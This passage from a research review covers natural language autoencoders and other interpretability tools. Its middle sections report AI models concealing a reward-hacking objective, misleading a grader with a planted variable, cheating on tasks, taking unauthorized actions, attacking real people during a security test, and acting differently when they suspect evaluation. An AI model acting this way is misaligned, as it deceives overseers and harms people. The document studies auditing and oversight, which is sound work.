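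The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim was more likely to be true if it had appeared in the explanations for earlier tokens. This is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because the same verbalizer writes all the explanations and neighboring activations have much in common. A reader can also catch an invented quotation by checking the original text. That check doesn't work for claims about a plan or a motive, and these experiments did not measure how often such claims are false.

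The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. They used different models and a different judge, and either could explain the disagreement, but better reconstruction did not make the explanations more truthful in either study.

Lek and colleagues also tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They gave a language model only an NLA's explanation and asked it questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense. They also asked it to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. Another judge checked each claim in the explanation against the text.

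| Target model | Questions answered correctly | Continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

An explanation can be mostly wrong and still useful. One source text gave the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart. The explanation correctly indicated that the text ended with someone's real name, but it gave three wrong names. A reader could still pick out the right continuation from among nine unrelated ones. The standard used for the last column may also be too strict for some claims, because the judge marked a claim as unsupported whenever the text didn't state or imply it. A true statement about what the model expected next could fail that test.

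### Why false details survive training

The verbalizer isn't penalized for a false claim if the reconstructor ignores it. Dingeto measured how often the reconstructor ignores specific claims in the released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B by changing 1,517 of them to false alternatives, one at a time. The reconstruction clearly depended on the original claim in only about 2% of cases. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information that the activation did contain. Still, masking an explanation's content words ruined the reconstruction and paraphrasing didn't, so the reconstructor seems to rely far more on the explanation's general subject than on its specifics.

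Many of the specifics may not be in the activation. Dingeto's probes recovered specific facts about three times less accurately than the general subject. A verbalizer that must write several detailed paragraphs from such an activation has to invent the missing details. The warm start may encourage this, since it trains the verbalizer to imitate Claude's summaries, which are full of examples from a passage the verbalizer can't see.

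The reconstructor is therefore a poor test of whether an explanation's claims are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one on average, but individual results were noisy. Denamganaï compared explanations with versions in which one claim had been made false, and the reconstructor did better with the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is barely distinguishable from chance. As Šekrst and Geld argue, a text can identify an activation without correctly explaining it.

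Lek and colleagues tried to fix the training signal. The usual reward depends only on the reconstructor's single best guess, so it can miss real information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right cancel out. The best single guess still has an average squared error of 2, the same as with no explanation, so the reward for this correct hint is zero.

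In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could be either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" lets the reconstructor choose "right", so training rewards the verbalizer for including it. Compared with standard training, this lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 83.7% to 71.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma 3 12B, while the explanations remained about as useful on average.

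### Four teams and a hidden objective

If single claims are this unreliable, an NLA's practical value depends on whether its explanations can lead an investigator to a correct conclusion. The most complete test of this repeats an experiment from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). In that experiment, other researchers had to work out the objective of the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit scoring biases and conceal that it did so.

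The biases are those of reward models, networks that imitate human judgment and score a chatbot's answers during training. Marks and colleagues made up 52 of them, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They trained Claude on invented documents that described these biases as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and hide why. The model also exploited the other five, which appeared only in the documents. Nothing connects the 52 behaviors except the belief that reward models favor them, so this is good evidence that the model had learned to seek high scores in general.

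Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. After an open investigation, they learned of one odd behavior and had to explain its cause and list other behaviors with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and each made its breakthrough by finding the invented documents in the training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the data, failed. Anthropic points out that four teams are too few for a fair comparison of methods.

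The best-performing team needed only one researcher and 90 minutes to find the documents. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors and looked through the active SAE features until it found one connected with reward-model biases. The researchers later entered the same sentence into an ordinary search of the training data and found the documents just as well, so the team's success did not show that the SAE features had extracted hidden knowledge from the model.

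SAEs did better when starting from an odd answer, such as a recipe for a chocolate omelette. Searching the data with that recipe returns more recipes. But while the model was writing such a recipe, features for reward-model biases were active alongside those for cooking, and switching the bias features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

That SAE had been trained on data that included the invented documents. In later experiments by Bricken and colleagues, AI agents passed the audit with an SAE trained on those documents and failed with one trained without them. The SAEs may therefore have served mainly as an index to the training data. Such an index would be little help if the auditor lacked the documents that caused the problem, or if no particular documents had caused it.

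### Repeating the audit without the documents

For the 2026 version, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text that left out the documents. The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the published experiment. It could always talk to the model, and depending on the run it could also use the NLA, the SAE or a search of the training data. To win, it had to discover that the model had learned that its odd behaviors exploited known flaws in reward models.

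Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA across the response, and found explanations that connected the behavior with known biases of reward models. The SAE had features for particular behaviors, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that linked them.

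When the agents could search all the training data, the NLA again raised their success rate, but the SAE did not. When they could search only the documents from the first stage of training, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. Agents limited to these documents also did better than agents with all the data, which tended to assume that the problem came from the later stages and looked there first. The NLA helped agents find the common cause, but it did not help them find significantly more of the individual behaviors.

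A success rate of 12% to 15% is useful if an auditor can make several attempts. Ten independent runs would include at least one correct report about 72% to 80% of the time, though the auditor would still have to work out which reports were correct. The exact rates also depend on the grading rules, which the researchers had changed because the earlier ones undervalued evidence found inside the model.

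It is also unclear how much of the information came from the activations rather than the NLA's own weights. The NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so the invented documents had already shaped its weights. Activation oracles have the same problem. The relevant phrases appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's reply, which suggests that the activation contributed. An auditor looking for a lead could use information from either source. But if the information came from the weights, the explanation would not be evidence of what the model was representing at that moment.

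In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) audited the models trained to play Taboo in another way. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of each trained model and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models, and further training on such differences improved the results on models left out of that training. This method works only when the auditor also has the original model.

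### Cost and the choice of layer

Training and running NLAs takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation produces about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer conversations impractical to read in full, so auditors, who often have to deal with longer ones, must choose which parts to examine and may miss a state that appears elsewhere. A linear probe can check every token with almost no extra compute.

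Each NLA also reads only one layer. The one for Qwen2.5 7B, for example, reads the output of block 20, where the model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* gives an FVE of 0.752. The choice of layer can determine what an auditor finds. In the hidden-objective audit, the successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model biases. An NLA at a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The auditor benefited from that earlier work, but someone investigating an unfamiliar model would not have such knowledge.

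The rhyme experiment gave a similar result. Besides steering, the researchers tried replacing the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited explanation. This had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it consistently changed the rhyme to "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, where the NLA was trained at the layer in which Lindsey and colleagues had already located the planning. An investigator who didn't know which layer to use could train NLAs at several, but would have to repeat the reinforcement learning for each one.

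## A disputed readout: did Claude know it was being tested?

When an NLA's explanation is that Claude thinks it is being tested, researchers have no independent record of Claude's thoughts to check it against. Such claims matter for safety because developers test a model before release to learn how it will behave afterward, and a model that recognizes the test may behave differently during it. If the model writes down its suspicion, researchers can take that into account. This is harder with unverbalized evaluation awareness, in which the model represents its situation as a test but doesn't mention this in its output or written reasoning.

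Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that their NLA detects this in Claude Opus 4.6. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to retire it and that Kyle is having an affair, and researchers watch whether it blackmails him. In the paper's transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test in its reasoning. But the NLA's explanations included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

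### Turning explanations into a percentage

To measure how common this is, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and ran the NLA on each one. A language model then judged whether each resulting explanation showed awareness of an evaluation. If at least one did, the researchers counted the transcript as showing awareness.

The grader had to separate explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe a task's format or subject. "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as referring to a test, because SWE-bench is a coding benchmark, but a mention of an Indian chemistry exam format did not. Two authors graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

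That figure is a poor guide to accuracy on whole transcripts, because a transcript counts as aware if any one of its 50 explanations is flagged. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of explanations, 78% of transcripts (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) would count as aware even if none were. The real error rate on ordinary text must be far lower, since the researchers found positives in only 4% of ordinary coding transcripts. If errors are independent, this implies fewer than one false positive per 1,000 explanations.

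### Three ways to change what Claude should believe

The researchers could not observe Claude's belief, so they changed conditions that should make it stronger or weaker and checked whether their measure followed.

The researchers first compared seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations with real use. The real transcripts came from internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and from conversations with users, including some that Anthropic's systems had flagged as harmful or as jailbreak attempts. Measured awareness was low across all the real transcripts. If the measure reacted to any harmful request, it would have been high in many of the flagged conversations. In Claude Code, 2 of 50 transcripts showed awareness by this measure, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

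The researchers used this 4% as a rough noise floor and found awareness above 5% on 10 of the 16 tests. On seven of the ten, Claude never verbalized any awareness. The floor is imprecise because 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so a test that scored 6% would not be clearly above it.

Next, they steered Claude by adding or subtracting a vector at every layer. They computed the vector by taking the activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and subtracting those for a matched control prompt. On all six tests they tried, steering toward awareness raised the measure and steering away from it lowered it, even on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two question-answering benchmarks where Claude never mentioned a test.

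Finally, the researchers had Claude rewrite the user prompts from eleven tests to make them more realistic. One GPQA question listed some laboratory measurements and asked which of four lettered options was the compound. In the new version, a user says "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized in lab" and asks for help identifying it. Awareness was equal or lower on all eleven tests, although several of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

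### When Claude says it and the NLA misses it

The blackmail test was the only one on which Claude verbalized awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, yet the NLA measure was lower than the verbalized rate. So in some transcripts, the NLA missed a suspicion that Claude had written down.

Random sampling explains part of this. Suppose a response is 5,000 tokens long and Claude states its suspicion in 20 of them. A sample of 50 random tokens would include at least one of those 20 only about 18% of the time. But the researchers also found that explanations for tokens right next to the statement did not express awareness, which sampling can't explain. Claude's own words are the closest thing this study has to an independent record, so the misses suggest that a lack of positive explanations in a transcript is weak evidence that Claude suspected nothing.

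Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions. A score of 20% does not mean that Claude thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested. The score also depends on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. If each explanation had a 0.5% chance of being positive, sampling 50 tokens would flag 22% of transcripts and sampling 100 would flag 39%, with no change in Claude.

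### What a successful reconstruction establishes

Šekrst and Geld raised a more basic objection in October 2026. NLA training rewards an explanation when the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. A successful reconstruction shows that the explanation is sufficient, meaning it contains enough information to identify the state. It doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, because a sentence can identify a state and still be wrong about what the state does.

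Their example is an explanation that describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half is an identifying claim and may be enough for the reconstructor to work. The second half is a characterizing claim. If the reconstructor doesn't use it, deleting it or replacing it with something false, such as "the model is estimating the reader's social class", would not change the score.

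If the reconstructor does use the second half, the score depends on where those words move the vector. Suppose the activation is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the state really leads the model to soften bad news. With invented numbers, the three versions might score as follows.

| Explanation | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Active on "sorry" and "unfortunately" | (0.8, 0.5, 0) | 0.01 |
| The same, plus "deciding to soften bad news" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.08 |
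| The same, plus "estimating the reader's social class" | (0.7, 0.7, 0) | 0.02 |

Here the only version that correctly explains the state scores worst. Suppressing the state could show which version is right. Claude should become blunter if the state softens bad news, whereas if the false version were true, suppression should change how Claude adapts to different readers.

The deletion experiments on the Opus 4.6 NLA showed that true claims help reconstruction more than false ones on average. But Šekrst and Geld point out that all the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiments did not test claims about what a state does.

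### A belief or an artificial prompt

The sentence "Claude believes this is a test" has the same two parts. It picks out a state and describes it as a belief about being tested. Šekrst and Geld accept that the three manipulations show some state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they argue that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks would have produced the same results.

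| Manipulation | If the state is a belief about being tested | If the state represents an artificial prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Tests compared with real use | Higher on tests | Higher on tests, whose prompts look more artificial |
| Steering toward "this is a test" | Rises | Rises if the vector also carries artificiality |
| More realistic prompts | Falls | Falls, because the edits remove artificial features |

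The objection is strongest for the realism edits. The rewritten chemistry question lost its lettered options, formal tone and exam-like wording together, so any of these changes could have lowered the score. The concern is realistic because Devbunova found that ordinary probes for evaluation awareness in a smaller model mainly tracked prompt format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) notes that her better-controlled probe also recovered a signal for the context itself, so a model can be sensitive to format and still recognize a test.

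Artificiality explains the steering result less well, because the researchers used matched prompts, only one of which stated that the model was being tested. A state representing the topic of testing would explain it better, and the measure seems to respond to that topic. Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were about designing evaluations, but neither was a test of Claude. The wording of the prompts may also matter. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that two directions built from different wordings of the same concept are much less alike than two built from one wording with different examples.

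Claude's belief that it is being tested is also hard to separate from a reaction to artificial prompts, because Claude might reasonably conclude from an artificial prompt that it is in a test. A more informative experiment would separate the two, for instance by having a student paste an exam question into an ordinary chat and ask for help with homework. The question would look like part of a benchmark, but the rest of the conversation would give Claude good reason to think the user is real.

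### Why not just ask?

A simpler method would be to ask Claude whether the conversation it has just had was an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA for two reasons. First, they want to know what Claude represented while it was responding, but if asked afterward, Claude could reread the whole conversation and combine clues it had not combined before. An NLA receives a single activation, so they expect it to have less opportunity for new inferences. Second, Claude might lie when asked, whereas training rewards the verbalizer for describing the activation as completely as possible.

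The first reason is right about timing. When researchers asked Claude how long a line of text was, the question itself brought the number into the J-space. But the verbalizer is a copy of Opus 4.6 and can make its own inferences. If an activation shows only that Claude is fixing a bug in a well-known Python project, the verbalizer might recognize this as typical of SWE-bench even if Claude had not.

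Šekrst and Geld respond to the second reason by arguing that a complete description could identify the state perfectly and still misstate what it does. People in Nisbett and Wilson's research were sincere about their reasons but often wrong. The NLA may therefore protect against a model that lies, but not against an unintended error in the verbalizer's description.

### From "rewarded" to "penalized"

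The best evidence that an NLA's claims can go beyond identification comes from the experiment in which Claude gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. The system prompt contained the formula

reward(x) = 0.2 × (x % 2 == 0),

which gives 0.2 for an even number and nothing for an odd one.

The researchers ran the NLA on the last character of the tag containing this formula, where Claude represented the reward strongly. They generated five explanations, changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in each, and averaged the five resulting steering vectors. Adding this average made Claude give odd numbers more often. They repeated the procedure ten times with new explanations, and Claude still always answered with numbers.

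Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanations capture a belief Claude forms before choosing a number. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading: the vector carries the content of the edit, and Claude responds as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. Even on this reading, the explanation correctly described something that influenced the answer, which reconstruction alone could not have shown. It remains unclear whether that something should be called a belief.

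The result doesn't carry over to evaluation awareness. The same explanations also suggested that Claude suspected an alignment evaluation, but the edit didn't change that part. An equivalent experiment would change "this is a safety evaluation" to "this is a real conversation" and test whether Claude then acts differently.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise treating explanations as hypotheses to check by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that this advice is harder to follow in the cases where people most need it. Researchers could look for faulty training data when an NLA explanation referred to Russian, but they have no record of whether Claude believed it was being tested. This makes checking harder but not impossible, because two rival explanations of a state can predict different behavior, and an experiment can then count against one of them.

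### Signs that Claude recognizes tests

Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic repeated the measurement with some better controls. It removed test transcripts in which the scenario or system prompt mentioned evaluation or monitoring, so the topic was less likely to explain a positive result. It then ran the NLA just before each of Claude's replies. In the remaining transcripts, 7.6% of replies showed evaluation awareness, mostly without Claude saying so, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In real coding sessions, only 7 of about 2,700 replies showed any. Anthropic cautions that false positives could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

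A separate probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the NLA, so it adds little support for the overall rate. Anthropic describes the probe as somewhat noisy, so the disagreement doesn't show which tool was wrong. The company is more confident in individual cases that both tools flagged. In one, a user of a fictional darknet marketplace asked Claude to buy highly enriched uranium. Claude refused and reasoned about nuclear proliferation as if the request were real, while the NLA's explanations described a safety evaluation.

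Other evidence doesn't depend on reading activations. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web-search benchmark while working on it and decrypted the answers. A log of the model's actions is a much better record than an NLA's explanation. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

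These findings make it likely that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognizes a test without saying so. They don't confirm any particular explanation or show that the NLA's rates for the 16 tests are accurate.

### Does awareness change what Claude does?

The most important claim for safety is that awareness of being tested makes Claude behave better than it otherwise would. In an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed three vectors related to testing, monitoring and behaving differently when observed. Misaligned behavior increased moderately, mostly because Claude cooperated more with misuse, while the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Random vectors had smaller effects or no clear effect.

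So representations related to being tested affect Claude's conduct. But the result would be the same if the vectors represented a more general suspicion that a request is contrived, since a less suspicious model might help more readily. And because the vectors came from contrasting prompts, the experiment did not test the NLA's description of any state.

Other cases involved no intervention. In one, during training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros. It used them anyway and added an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, to its script. The NLA's explanations described this as a trick to mislead a grader, although Claude never mentioned a grader. The variable makes that interpretation plausible, but Anthropic did not test whether any internal reasoning about a grader caused Claude to add it.

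A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave well. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1, an AI investigator used an NLA to review transcripts that the company's monitoring had flagged as concerning. In some, the model apparently regarded the situation as a test and behaved well without saying so. In others, it apparently thought the environment was fake and took an unauthorized action anyway.

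Anthropic's more recent figures depend on a claim about behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness on 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. A transcript gets a 6 only if the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. The judge makes this characterizing claim by reading what an investigator found, without changing the state to see whether the choice changes. cheema also criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much awareness alters the model's behavior, or in which direction.

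In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a simple, direct experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2 with more safeguards, using a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. The experiment also shows only what the model does when told about a test, which may differ from what it does when it silently suspects one.

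A model may openly state a suspicion that it is being tested and still act for another reason. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Researchers who had only an NLA explanation with the words "the model thinks this is a simulation" could easily have mistaken that thought for the cause of the attack.

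## Exports without words: chess ideas and translated vectors

People understand the phrase "thinks it is being tested", so they can argue about whether a readout applies it correctly. But a network may also represent things that no human language has a word for. The Jacobian lens would miss these, because the J-space covers only what a model could put into words, and an NLA would have to describe them in existing words. Researchers can instead export a state as a set of examples or as a vector for another model, and test whether the recipient can use it.

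### Looking for new ideas in AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to try this because AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, plays better than any person and learned only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes recovered many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first released in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't have.

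Like the linear probes that read the Othello board, their method treats a concept as a direction in activation space. But nobody can label positions for an unknown idea, so the researchers used AlphaZero's own preferences. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, settles on a best line of play and rejects weaker ones. If z⁺_t is the activation after t moves of the best line and z⁻_t is the activation at the same point in a weaker one, the researchers look for a vector v that solves

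minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every t.

The vector must score the best line at least as high as the alternative at every step. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of its entries, favors a vector with few nonzero entries. A working version also has to exclude the zero vector, which meets every condition. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

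Suppose the best line has the activations (1, 0, 2) and (2, 1, 3), and a weaker line has (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1). The vector (0, 0, 1) works because it scores the best line 2 and 3 and the weaker one 1 and 1. The vector (0, −1, 0) also works, with scores of 0 and −1 against −1 and −2. But it fails on a second weaker line that branches off after the first move and leads to (2, 0, 2), which it scores 0 against the best line's −1. The vector (0, 0, 1) still works there, with 3 against 2. To rule out vectors like (0, −1, 0), Schut and colleagues compared each best line with several weaker ones that branched off at different points.

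### Teaching a weaker network first

This search produces many vectors, some of which represent well-known ideas or fit only one position. To filter them, the researchers collected other positions in which the same vector favored AlphaZero's best line. Each position, paired with AlphaZero's continuation, is a puzzle with a solution.

They then tested whether the puzzles could teach another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of a concept's puzzles. They trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. In the examples the researchers show, students learned much more from a concept's puzzles than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Students trained on the puzzles also improved more on random positions, so the puzzles may have been better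 training material in general, as well as teaching a particular idea.

The researchers then filtered for novelty. They ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and found a set of basic directions for each collection. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions could always rebuild its vector more accurately than the human ones, which removed another 27.1%. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters. A concept that passes is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but people may still have had the idea.

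### Four grandmasters

The researchers tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last stages. They never gave the grandmasters a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

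| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four participants went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the variation between concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.32. With the larger error, the gain would probably still be more than chance, though much less clearly so, and it comes from only four people.

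It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The researchers acknowledge that the training may have prompted them to look for strange moves in general, although players at this level do that anyway. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped to settle this, but the researchers ran that comparison only with the student network.

One concept shows why they used puzzles. In one position, a grandmaster chose to develop White's bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black to advance a pawn to h6, then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, though the detour seems to achieve little. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better game, but would be losing if the pawn weren't on h6. The grandmaster solved none of this concept's four puzzles before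 training and two afterward.

The researchers describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive goals. That description would fit a great deal of good chess, and they warn that it may not capture the concept fully. They also mapped the concept's connections to known ones, such as control of space, but these connections don't define it. The puzzles conveyed something that the description would not have, at least to people who already knew a huge amount about chess.

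Successful teaching doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the vector to choose its moves, because the researchers found the vector by comparing lines that AlphaZero had already ranked. To show that it does, they would have to change the vector and see whether the ranking changes.

### Coining a word

Puzzles work for chess because every position has a best move to check an answer against. For language models, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing new words, or neologisms. They argue that familiar labels encourage people to see human concepts in a machine. Researchers found a network unit that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded them that the network's concept might differ from the human one.

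Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe anything if the description is long enough, but say this would be impractical. Someone who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would struggle to talk about houseboats. Their case for new words is therefore mostly about convenience and precision, and doesn't require concepts that language can never express.

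Researchers create a word by adding one token to a model's vocabulary and training only that token's embedding. The training examples are requests containing the new word, each paired with a preferred and a rejected response. The word comes to mean whatever makes the preferred responses more likely. Because no other weights change, the model behaves exactly as before on prompts without the word.

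Most of their demonstrations taught the model a human idea. For example, when Google's Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it chose 5 or 7 so often that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Teaching it a word for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

In a demonstration that went in the other direction, the researchers had Gemma score its own responses and trained a word on the difference between the ones it rated highest and lowest. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused on the grounds that the recipe might be unsafe. Gemma rated the first kind of response 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second kind 3.2. The difference is small, partly because Gemma scores almost everything a 4, but the refusal did show something about its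 standards, since refusals were often among the responses it rated lowest.

### "Give me a lack answer"

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether a model could explain its new words. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B on words for seven kinds of response, such as flattering or deliberately wrong ones, then asked it for synonyms and descriptions of each word. They checked each answer by what they call plug-in evaluation, which meant replacing the new word in the prompt with the synonym or description and measuring whether the model behaved the same way.

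The table shows how much of the difference between Gemma's normal responses and the training examples each version reproduced. A score above 100% means the version went further than the examples.

| Type of response | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
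| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the descriptions worked almost as well as the words. The clearest exception was frequent use of "like", where the word worked but its description mostly didn't. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash compiled each description from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, so the descriptions could reflect features of those answers that Gemma never described.

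The oddest result came from an informal experiment with a new word for single-sentence answers, for which Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4, although Gemini had never encountered the new word. Unusual adjectives don't always shorten responses, since "record", another of Gemma's suggestions, had no effect in the main tests.

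Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. The word predicts the model's behavior but explains almost nothing to a human reader, which makes it the opposite of a plausible but unfaithful explanation. It would still pass plug-in evaluation, which measures only how a description affects a model's behavior.

People had chosen all seven kinds of response, so these results don't show that a new word can capture a concept that people lack. Another experiment came closer by using responses that a Gemini model considered more probable than a reference response. Nobody can easily describe what such responses have in common. Gemma produced them 67% of the time when the prompt used a new word for this quality, compared with 28% when it contained five examples instead.

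A learned word can also have advantages over a full definition. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trained an embedding for a new word on definitions of a concept, such as hallucination. Using the word increased the behavior, and negating it had the opposite effect. For recasting, in which a language teacher repeats a student's sentence in corrected form, putting all the definitions in the prompt sometimes had a stronger effect than using the word, but often made the model neglect its other instructions.

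### Translating vectors between models

An export can also go to another model, which doesn't need words. One example is text embeddings, in which a model represents a whole passage as a single vector. Search engines use these vectors to find passages with similar meanings. Two models give the same passage different vectors, often of different lengths, so a program built for one model's vectors can't use the other's.

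The simplest way to translate one model's vectors into another's is to embed many passages with both models and learn a map from the matching pairs. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, developed vec2vec, a method that doesn't need matching pairs. It needs a collection of vectors from each model, but the two collections can come from different texts.

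An input adapter for each model, A₁ or A₂, converts its vectors to a common format. A shared network T processes the result, and an output adapter, B₁ or B₂, converts it to the format of either model. Translating a vector x from the first model to the second, and a vector y in the other direction, gives

F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x))), F₂(y) = B₁(T(A₂(y))).

Training has two main requirements. The first, called cycle consistency, is that a vector translated to the other space and back should end up close to where it started, so F₂(F₁(x)) ≈ x. The second is that vectors from the two models should be indistinguishable after conversion to the common format. The researchers encourage this with adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to tell them apart.

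Cycle consistency isn't enough by itself. A translator that turned every passage about cooking into one about law, and then turned it back, would pass perfectly. Finding the correct match also depends on the overall arrangement of the vectors. Suppose each model's vectors form three clusters, for cooking, sport and law. If the distances between the clusters are 1, 2 and 2.5 in both models, the two triangles line up in only one way, which matches each topic correctly. If all three distances were equal, the triangles would line up in six ways, and there would be no way to tell from the distances which was right. Real embeddings have far more structure than three clusters, but the method still depends on the two models arranging texts in similar ways. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), aims for the same result with linear transformations.

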